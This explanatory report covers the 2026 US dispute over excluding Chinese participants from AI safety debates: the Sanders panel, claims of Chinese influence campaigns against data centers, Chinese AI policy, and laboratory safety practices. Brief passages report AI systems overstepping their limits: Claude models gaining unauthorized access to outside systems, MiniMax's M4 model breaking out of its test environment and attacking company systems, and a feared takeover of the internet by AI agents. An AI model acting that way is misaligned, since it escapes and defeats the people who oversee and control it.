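# Should Foreign Rivals Be Excluded from US Debates about AI Safety?

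## What is the dispute about?

During 2026, American politicians, officials and think tanks argued over whether people and organisations with ties to rival states, above all China, should have any part in US debates about AI safety. AI safety means work and policy to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Supporters of exclusion argue that China is racing the United States for the lead in AI and gains if Americans slow down, so anyone who answers to its government has a motive to encourage a slowdown. Opponents reply that an AI system nobody can control would endanger every country, that whether a warning is correct doesn't depend on who gives it, and that measures against foreign participants tend to silence Americans too.

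### The panel at the Capitol

The disagreement intensified over a panel discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, held at the US Capitol on April 29, 2026. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke in person. Two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was broadcast live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, published a full transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety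 cooperation*, but dated the event April 30, probably because it was already 7 a.m. that day for the guests in China.

Both guests hold posts close to the Chinese state. Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and dean of its Schwarzman College and its institute for international AI governance. He also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which is backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of Xue's committee. When Sanders introduced the two men, he mentioned their committee posts, Zeng's seat on a United Nations advisory board, and Xue's fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

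Their requests were fairly general. Xue wanted people to drop the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. He granted that the two are rivals, but proposed that they look for "safe zones" where their interests overlap. Safety was the obvious one, and he suggested that American and Chinese scientists could develop standards and technical protocols together. He also wanted both countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. Zeng spoke about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at everything. He argued that no one has scientific evidence of a way to keep it safe, and recalled that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a halt to it. He also opposed letting AI make any decision about nuclear weapons.

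Neither guest mentioned American data centers or chip export limits. The other two panelists gave US lawmakers the most pointed advice. Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drug and car makers do, and Krueger said of the current course, "We absolutely need to stop it."

### The objections and Sanders's reply

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the event before it took place. In a post quoted by Responsible Statecraft, he criticised Sanders for bringing in "foreign nationals" to instruct Americans on AI regulation. He said the greater danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, his objection applies to British or Canadian advice as much as to Chinese advice. But none of the critics named here complained about Krueger, who works at a Canadian university.

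Fox News collected objections that were more plainly about China. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said he respected Sanders's worries about AI but thought them overstated. He agreed that Americans should be asking about child safety and lost jobs, but said they should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party in those discussions". ("Foreign adversary" is also a US legal label for certain governments, including China's and Russia's.) Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the lack of reciprocity. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup whose founders had already moved to Singapore. Harrigan wrote that China was shutting American companies out of its best AI while Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in Washington.

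The Washington Post's editorial board criticized the idea of cooperation more than the choice of guests, in an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". In a line quoted by Pekingnology, the board wrote that the two academics had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". That is a loose summary, since the transcript shows Xue mentioning UN bodies in a list of existing efforts that he calls fragmented and less effective than they should be.

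Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) records the answer Sanders gave reporters that day. President Trump was about to travel to China to meet its leader, Xi Jinping, and Sanders said that if the two presidents could meet, so could the two countries' leading scientists. He accepted that the countries compete over technology but said they could still work together to keep AI safe.

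### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's claim

These reactions concerned one evening, but Sam Lyman turned the complaint into a general rule on May 18 in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). He agreed that making AI safe should be a top priority for policymakers, but argued that "an honest conversation about AI safety requires filtering any foreign influence". He applied the same logic to disputes over data centers, the large computing sites that run AI.

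The institute is a think tank that works on bitcoin policy and argues that national security depends on American leadership in computing infrastructure. Lyman, its head of research, was previously a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent at the Treasury, where he helped shape the administration's message on AI and other subjects. Before that, he was public policy director of Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company. A halt to data center construction would threaten that line of business. None of this refutes Lyman's findings, and his biography at the end of the report discloses both jobs. But it complicates judging participants by what they stand to gain, because many Americans in this debate stand to gain something too.

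Lyman described the panel as the culmination of an influence campaign with three streams: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American nonprofits financed by a US expatriate in Shanghai, and donations from foreign billionaires. He left it to investigators to establish whether the streams coordinate. He also pointed out that Xue is a Counsellor of the State Council, an advisory post under China's cabinet, which Sanders had not mentioned. Lyman wrote that Xue used the Senate platform to repeat an argument against US chip export controls that he had made on CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, but the transcript of the Capitol panel contains no such argument. Lyman also wrote that the CGTN interview took place less than three months before the panel. It took place in February 2025, fourteen months before.

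Lyman accepted that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over safe AI development, and the filtering rule applies only "until then". That day had arguably arrived by the time he published. Four days earlier, David Lawder had reported for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026), based on an interview with Bessent, that the two governments' delegations were discussing AI at the Beijing summit.

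### AI safety and data centers

Lyman's report covers two debates with different subjects. The AI safety debate is about whether developers can keep very capable systems under control and stop others from misusing them, and which tests, limits or treaties would help. Acting on the answers is mostly up to national governments and AI companies. The other debate is about data centers. People who fight a data center usually live near it or pay the same electric utility. They worry about power bills, water and the strain on the grid, and they take their case to a county board or a state legislature. A person can oppose a data center without worrying about superintelligence, and vice versa.

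The two get mixed partly because data centers house the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so stopping their construction also slows AI down, whatever the motive. Local anger about data centers also gives a politician who worries about AI in general a large audience. Sanders's opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed new data centers in their own community.

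Sanders put both causes into one bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, five weeks before the panel, would impose a data center moratorium, a temporary legal halt to building or upgrading these sites. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him. The halt would cover any site that companies use to develop or operate AI models at scale, along with sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. It would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. Some conditions concern safety, such as a requirement that the federal government review and approve AI products before release to ensure, among other things, that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". Others come from local disputes, such as no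 increase in consumers' electricity bills, a veto for affected communities, and no public subsidies. Still others concern union jobs and sharing AI's profits with workers.

AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill had little prospect of passing either chamber. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the sponsors described the bill as a way to "slow down the development of AI to give democracy a chance to catch up".

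Critics focus on that sentence when they treat the panel and the bill as one thing. Townhall's *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026) treats "platforming" the two Chinese guests as bad in itself, and argues that doing so while trying to stop American data centers raised the question of whose side Sanders was on. But another section of the bill is hard to reconcile with this reading. It would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. China has no statute that meets the bill's whole list, so the section would cut China off from American AI chips. Lyman treats opposition to chip export controls as a sign of Beijing's influence, but he does not mention that the bill he traces to that influence would tighten those controls.

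Sanders has also pursued safety measures unrelated to construction. On May 11, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked Trump and Xi to let scientists agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior and to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence. In September he announced legislation to ban it permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The distinction also matters for the evidence, because apart from the two guests' own articles and interviews, the state media items that Lyman cites are mainly about electricity prices, power equipment and local bans on data centers. If those items had changed Americans' minds, it would have been about data centers, and the case for excluding foreigners from discussions of AI control would need other support.

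### Four kinds of exclusion

People who say rivals should stay out of the debate may mean any of four measures, and the drawbacks of these measures differ considerably.

The mildest is disclosure of foreign ties, which lets everyone speak but tells the audience who pays or employs the speaker. The main American disclosure law is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. Although Lyman talks about filtering, his recommendations go no further than disclosure. He wants Congress to require nonprofits that advocate on policy to disclose their foreign funding, federal agencies to act on the Shanghai-financed network's failure to register under FARA, and local officials to insist on knowing who funds the groups that lobby them. Xue and Zeng could still have appeared as they did in April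 if all three measures had been in force.

Takedowns of covert activity target people who hide their identity. For example, a social media company may delete accounts that pose as worried residents of Ohio while someone in China writes the posts. The panel gave no grounds for a takedown, because the guests appeared under their own names and titles. Lyman wrote of his own evidence, "None of this is hidden."

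Withholding an official platform means that a lawmaker or agency declines to invite someone, who remains free to publish, lecture and give interviews elsewhere. Harrigan's complaint about the seat at the table concerns this kind of exclusion, as does the complaint in Townhall. Sobolik's probably does too, although his word "partner" could also cover joint research outside Congress. The worry is that speaking at the Capitol gives people standing. It has some basis, since Tsinghua University afterwards publicised the event as "a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars".

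The strictest form of exclusion is a ban on contact or speech, such as a law against American researchers discussing safety tests with colleagues at a Chinese state university. None of the critics named here proposed one. Jack Butler came nearest in *Bernie the Dupe*, a newsletter from the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages. He asked whether Americans should collaborate with China on AI and answered "No." He argued that Beijing uses its best technology for repression and wants to displace the United States as the leading power. Butler conceded that Washington and Moscow had limited nuclear weapons together, "to some extent", but said that the Soviets often broke their word and kept it only because of American force.

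Bessent fits none of these neatly. His post before the panel seems to reject all foreign advice, yet two weeks later in Beijing he said that the US and Chinese governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. Presumably he objected in April because a senator had chosen the Chinese participants and the subject, and he thought the administration should choose them. Some advocates of AI safety hold a similar view. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that makes the case for safety to conservatives. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, he called the Chinese Communist Party "our adversary" but also wanted the US government to talk to China about AI "from a position of strength".

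Sanders's reply about Trump and Xi is therefore a good answer to Butler, who rejects collaboration as such, but Sobolik and Lyman can accept it and still object. A president at a summit bargains on behalf of the United States and can walk away, whereas a panel for congressional staff helps to form American opinion before any bargaining starts. In July, after Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments planned AI talks for September, Sanders claimed that events had proved him right. "Better late than never," he wrote, in a post that Webull's *Bernie Sanders Says Critics Were Wrong After Report Reveals US-China AI Talks* reproduced. He had a point about the value of talking to China, but the planned talks were between governments, and his critics had objected to who gets to address Congress.

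## What does China say it wants from AI?

The case for exclusion rests on the claim that China wants to lead in AI. Its supporters quote Xi Jinping as saying that AI will help the country "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". The quotation is genuine and comes from the official summary of a speech that Xi gave on October 31, 2018, to the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the full text in *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). Xi called the faster development of AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining that initiative. He also told officials to guard against the technology's risks.

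### The 2018 readout

Under Xi, the Politburo has held a "collective study session" about every six weeks, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Each session takes up one policy issue. An invited expert lectures, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes a readout, a summary that mostly paraphrases Xi, but the party releases no transcript.

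Party functionaries choose the expert for these meetings and work on the lecture with them until it matches the leader's priorities, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. One professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually publicize a view the leader already holds, though policy sometimes follows. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry issued guidance on blockchain that quoted a 2019 session.

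A readout is therefore good evidence of what Xi wants officials to treat as important, but it shows little about the leaders' disagreements and is unlikely to mention secret operations. It is also written mainly for a domestic audience. DigiChina's editors noted that official media gave considerably less detail about the 2018 session in English than in Chinese, so it would be hard to dismiss the passage on risk as reassurance for foreigners.

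In that passage Xi told officials to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks" and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also wanted more research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI, and laws to deal with them. These points take up a few lines of a long text that is mostly about research, industry and public services, and they come soon after an instruction to use AI more in policing and public security. Still, quoting only the line about competition leaves out the policy's concern with risk.

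The Chinese word translated as "secure", *anquan*, also means "safe", and translators use both. A reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether Xi meant AI that doesn't malfunction, AI that hackers can't break into, AI that doesn't threaten the party, or all three.

### The goal from 2017 to 2026

Xi was restating a goal that China's cabinet, the State Council, had set a year earlier. In the text, available in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), the State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to seize the strategic initiative. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic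 theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also listed dangers, such as lost jobs and privacy violations, and wanted China to have its first AI laws and be able to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025.

The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 25, 2025. By then the United States had spent more than two years restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with the quality of its models. In the readout CSET translated, Xi spoke of the need to "win superiority in the field of AI". Self-reliance had been a theme in 2018, but now he was more specific, telling officials to concentrate on high-end microchips and foundational software. He wanted the whole system to be "autonomously controllable", which here means free of dependence on foreigners. When he turned to safety later in the speech, he asked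 for "controllability" in a different sense.

Xi also went further on risk, saying that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calling for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* gathers specialists' reactions. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, said that Chinese leaders had never called AI risks unprecedented and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But they noted that Xi had named no particular technology or scenario. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. She found no mention of large language models, or of the superintelligence that worries people in Silicon Valley.

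The specialists disagreed about what kind of race Xi had in mind. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China's leaders expected to win by putting AI to use throughout the economy and were not pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the same text as "game on for AI supremacy". If Loke is right, Beijing has less reason to want American laboratories slowed, because it expects to win mainly on adoption. A pause in building the most advanced American models would still help China by giving its developers time to catch up.

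In the 2025 readout, Xi called AI an "international public good". The ChinaTalk contributor thought Xi might have picked up the phrase from the circle of Xue Lan, one of the two Chinese guests at Sanders's panel. Xue has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, though on other subjects, and was the lead author of a report that described AI *safety* as a "global public good", meaning that everyone benefits when somebody prevents an accident. But the contributor pointed out that Xi was referring to the spread of AI's benefits to poorer countries, which would also widen the market for Chinese AI.

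China's newest statement of the goal is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), China's legislature passed the plan in March 2026, with a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help the country lead in AI and other technologies. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, includes the familiar aim to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition", although that sentence concerns the economy as a whole. For AI, the plan calls for more computing power, better chips and much wider use in factories, hospitals and government offices. It mentions AGI only in half a sentence, about "exploring pathways" towards it.

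Readers disagree about the plan's tone. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes the government as "remarkably subdued" about AI. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and points out military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". He also compares the plan with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Next to that, the Chinese wording is fairly mild. Both governments openly want to lead, so China's ambition is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

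On safety, the planners repeated Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added risk management throughout an AI system's life. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, found a surprising amount of detail on safety for such a document, but the only concrete harms it found were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", which do not include loss of control over AI.

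American critics have described another way China might pursue the lead. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that Beijing deliberately spreads open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that other countries come to depend on them. The committee found these models already widely used across the American economy, largely because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best. This strategy would work better if American companies slowed down, but it doesn't require them to.

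### Political content and accidents

Chinese AI rules mostly deal with different dangers from those in the American safety debate. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, drew this distinction in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Americans argue over safety and speed, that is, how fast to build powerful models when nobody is sure how to secure them. In China the main tension is between speed and control, and the party's immediate worry is that AI will weaken its command of information and social order.

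The binding rules reflect that worry. The Cyberspace Administration of China, a party body, supervises what AI services may produce. It also runs algorithm registration, security assessments, and the labeling of synthetic images, audio and text. Wagner and Zhou wrote in 2025 that the regulations in force focused mainly on political content, privacy and bias. Some of them protect ordinary people as well as the party, since labels on fake videos can expose both fraud and political forgery. But Lee judged that Chinese developers usually have more to fear from violating rules on politically sensitive content, which can endanger their business, than from any future threshold for dangerous capabilities.

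The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out the same priorities in an essay in September 2026. He listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more technology made in China but, as Lee pointed out, he did not call for slowing down.

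Rules against accidents and misuse are newer and weaker. The science ministry helped issue trial rules for the ethical review of research, and legislators added some language on AI safety when they revised the Cybersecurity Law. In September 2026 the authorities published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and the use of AI to create biological dangers, but it is a policy document, not a law. As of March, a comprehensive AI law did not appear imminent, according to the newsletter analysis of the Five-Year Plan. Officials have since announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI. Lee found that the people in China who work on catastrophic risk have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

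The two kinds of rule overlap somewhat in practice. A regulator that can demand a security assessment because a chatbot might criticise the party could also demand one because a model might help someone build a weapon. The party also has reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control, whether or not it cares about foreigners. It is still uncertain whether Beijing will use its powers to guard against these dangers.

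### What Chinese laboratories test

Until now, Chinese companies' commitments to test for severe risks have mostly been voluntary. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI developers made in Seoul in 2024. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by an industry alliance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further, drawing up a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities.

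The broadest count of companies' safety disclosures comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and nine of those had results by launch day. For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure.

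This is a poor record of disclosure, but it doesn't show how much the companies test. They may test in private, and Lee cites a report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The count also starts in 2021, well before most developers anywhere published such tests, and it treats every release equally, which can hide better practice on the few most powerful models. Judging whether Chinese companies are worse than American ones would require the same count for American releases.

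Chinese AI companies' safety practices improved in the autumn of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), gives several examples. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had outside evaluators examine whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system. Moonshot made its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less capable of hacking, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba kept the stronger version of its newest model closed.

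In early December, Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported in the state-run Global Times that DeepSeek had adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax said that its new M4 model had found ways to break out of its test environment and attack the company's own systems. The company left some of the model's abilities out of the public version and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. These are the companies' own accounts, relayed with approval by a state newspaper. But a company whose main selling point is that anyone can download its model gives something up when it holds back features and weights. Such choices are hard to explain if Chinese developers see AI risk only as a story to tell Americans.

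### Beijing's answer to the slowdown calls

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, was asked about the essay. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called instead for "open and inclusive development".

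Amodei had raised two fears, and it isn't clear which Guo meant. One was that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. The other was that China would take the lead in AI. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, that Amodei warned a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also wrote that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation.

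Xinhua presented Guo's remark as a response to the calls for a slowdown, while Global Times connected it to Amodei's comments about China. The Global Times article that day, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also repeated recent American warnings about AI without disputing them. These included Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four incidents, and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. So Chinese state media were willing to repeat evidence that AI is dangerous, but they objected to the suggestion that China is the danger.

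They were hostile to the slowdown as well. Lee notes that Chinese state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". On September 24, the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed the views of Chinese experts in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). The experts said that Americans who wanted to slow AI and Americans who refused to stop both aimed to contain China and preserve American dominance.

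China passed up a chance to encourage a slowdown in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it spreads alarm about AI to slow the United States. The heads of three leading American AI companies had just backed a slowdown, and President Trump was resisting it on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing could have weakened his main argument by expressing support or offering to discuss limits, but it did neither. Trump, who called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, was soon able to write that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

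A defender of the theory could answer that praise from Beijing would have ruined the slowdown's chances in Washington, so Beijing would have publicly condemned the slowdown even if it was secretly encouraging it. That is possible, but if both praise and condemnation count as support for the theory, public statements can't be used to test it, and its defenders need evidence of covert activity.

A simpler explanation is that Beijing rejects limits that would bind China too, and wouldn't mind if Americans limited only themselves. Amodei's proposal was a bad deal for China on its face. He wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead, and he wanted the chip restrictions to stay. Agreeing to slow down on those terms would have meant agreeing to remain second. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, made this complaint in Global Times,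 saying that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". In the same interview he faulted Washington for letting its rivalry with China push safety aside, which comes close to telling Americans to regulate AI whatever China does.

This explanation also fits the emphasis on data centers in the state media items Lyman collected. A local ban on data centers restrains American companies but not Chinese ones, so Beijing could welcome it and still reject a joint slowdown.

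But the explanation is too simple. The experts whom Sputnik cited also attacked the American slowdown camp, which would be odd if Beijing simply wanted that camp to win. And China does accept some limits on its own AI, through its content rules, its planned legislation and its companies' recent decisions to hold features back. Beijing probably objects most to limits that Americans design and that keep China behind. Foreign ministry replies and newspaper articles can't establish how it would react to a slowdown that bound only the United States, since Amodei hadn't proposed one.

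On either explanation, China would still gain if the United States slowed down alone. Xi's words from 2018 are fair evidence that it would value that gain, but not that it has done anything to bring a slowdown about. When Xi told officials how to gain the initiative, he talked about research, chips, data and training more engineers, and neither Politburo readout mentions slowing anyone else. That doesn't rule out such a plan, because a government that had one would be unlikely to publish it. But the United States has the same motive towards China and acts on it openly, by limiting chip sales. Anyone who alleges a hidden Chinese campaign therefore needs evidence beyond motive, such as the accounts, payments or instructions behind it.

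## Have Chinese operations changed American opinion about AI?

Some evidence of that sort exists, though it concerns data centers. Most of it comes from *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which OpenAI published on June 10, 2026. OpenAI described two covert influence operations (organised attempts by a foreign actor to shape opinion or policy). The people behind them had used ChatGPT to produce posts, and OpenAI banned their accounts.

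Intent, activity, reach and effect each need their own evidence. An operator may want to sway Americans but post very little, even a large number of posts may go unread, and people who read them may not change their minds. Most of what investigators have published concerns activity.

### OpenAI's two cases

OpenAI called the first operation "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and requested answers in English and Chinese. OpenAI doesn't offer its service in China, so they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They asked for short comments and cartoons that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. Accounts posing as ordinary Americans then posted the results on X, next to links to real news stories.

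Their favorite subject was a capacity auction held by PJM, a grid operator. In a capacity auction, the grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available in a later year. PJM's auction had ended at the highest price the rules allowed and still fell short of its reliability target, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The posts drew on real news from a genuine regional newspaper, and OpenAI objected mainly to the false identities of the people posting it.

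The operators also had ChatGPT edit their reports, write code to automate logins and tidy up lists of usernames. One report laid out a plan to invent people with believable daily lives on Facebook, have the fake accounts interact with each other, buy advertisements, and keep spare accounts in case Facebook deleted the first ones. These documents are good evidence of intent, since the operators didn't write them for the public. But data centers were only part of their work. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, and posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to coax a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, into criticizing American policy.

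The people behind the second operation, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. They wanted the cartoons to show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. They also asked for material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. The X accounts that posted this material had ties to other fake accounts, whose supposed owners complained from late 2025 that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. OpenAI said the complaints were entirely false and found no sign that anyone had written them with ChatGPT. It linked the two groups of accounts because they reposted each other and quoted the same stranger's post within hours.

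OpenAI judged that both groups were likely in China, but it was less certain who gave the orders. The data center group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. People in the tariff group used the vocabulary of China's police system, and one called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform. But OpenAI "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". It did not name a company or client, or publish any order from Beijing.

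The finding is serious because a provincial office that pays for fake American personas is still part of the Chinese state. But it doesn't show that China's leaders have a plan for American data centers, because the contractor may have chosen the subject. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, went further, arguing that the groups' behavior makes it seem unlikely that the Chinese Communist Party directed them.

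OpenAI has a commercial stake because it needs data centers and the tariff network attacked OpenAI's product. Only OpenAI can see what the operators typed, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that his team saw no signs the operators had succeeded in interfering with it, according to an NPR story carried as Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). This assessment is easier to believe than the attribution because it runs against the company's interest. A firm that wanted to discredit opponents of data centers would have had reason to exaggerate the operations' success.

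### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI measured that lack of success using the scale Nimmo (2020) devised in *The Breakout Scale*. People who expose an influence operation seldom know its goals and can't easily question its audience, so Nimmo used what outsiders can observe, chiefly how many platforms and communities the material reached and who repeated it.

| Category | How far the operation got |
|---|---|
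| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream news media repeated its material |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeated its material |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or it called for violence |

OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One because the activity stayed on one platform and most posts drew little or no visible engagement. It said it had found no "meaningful breakout" from the data center campaign, but also that the operators posted on several platforms, which could make that campaign Category Two. All the examples OpenAI showed came from X, so the difference between the two campaigns is small.

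OpenAI has rated some Russian operations higher. In the summer of 2026 it put a campaign that promoted a "sovereignty index" at the low end of Category Three, according to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. In October it put another in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In that case Russians apparently used an invented woman named Mia Clark to control a research center in Latin America, whose local employees seem not to have known whom they worked for.

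The scale measures how widely an operation spreads more than how much effect it has. A cartoon could travel widely and persuade nobody. The scale could also miss an operation that succeeds by influencing a handful of officials, a weakness that *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses. The data center accounts used hashtags and comic strips to address the general public, so their tiny audience is a fair sign that they failed.

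### X's farm of 200,000 accounts

On August 27, X announced that its safety team had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts that it suspected were Chinese and misrepresented who ran them. X said 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. X did not name the accounts, explain how it had connected them to China, or disclose how many people had seen the posts. It also did not explain what the other accounts were doing.

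Many readers saw the news under the Axios headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which claims that the accounts influenced public opinion. The article reports only that the accounts existed and posted. It also quotes a former Twitter executive who doubted the theory and cites polls showing that opposition to data centers is real.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs a center at Clemson University that studies online disinformation, checked the claim. He searched the university's data from suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. He told Business Insider, as TNW reported, that the search returned 90 posts, all from January, by accounts that had posted two or three times each before X suspended them. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. His search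 covered one hashtag and may have missed more successful accounts among the 200. X could settle the matter by publishing its figures.

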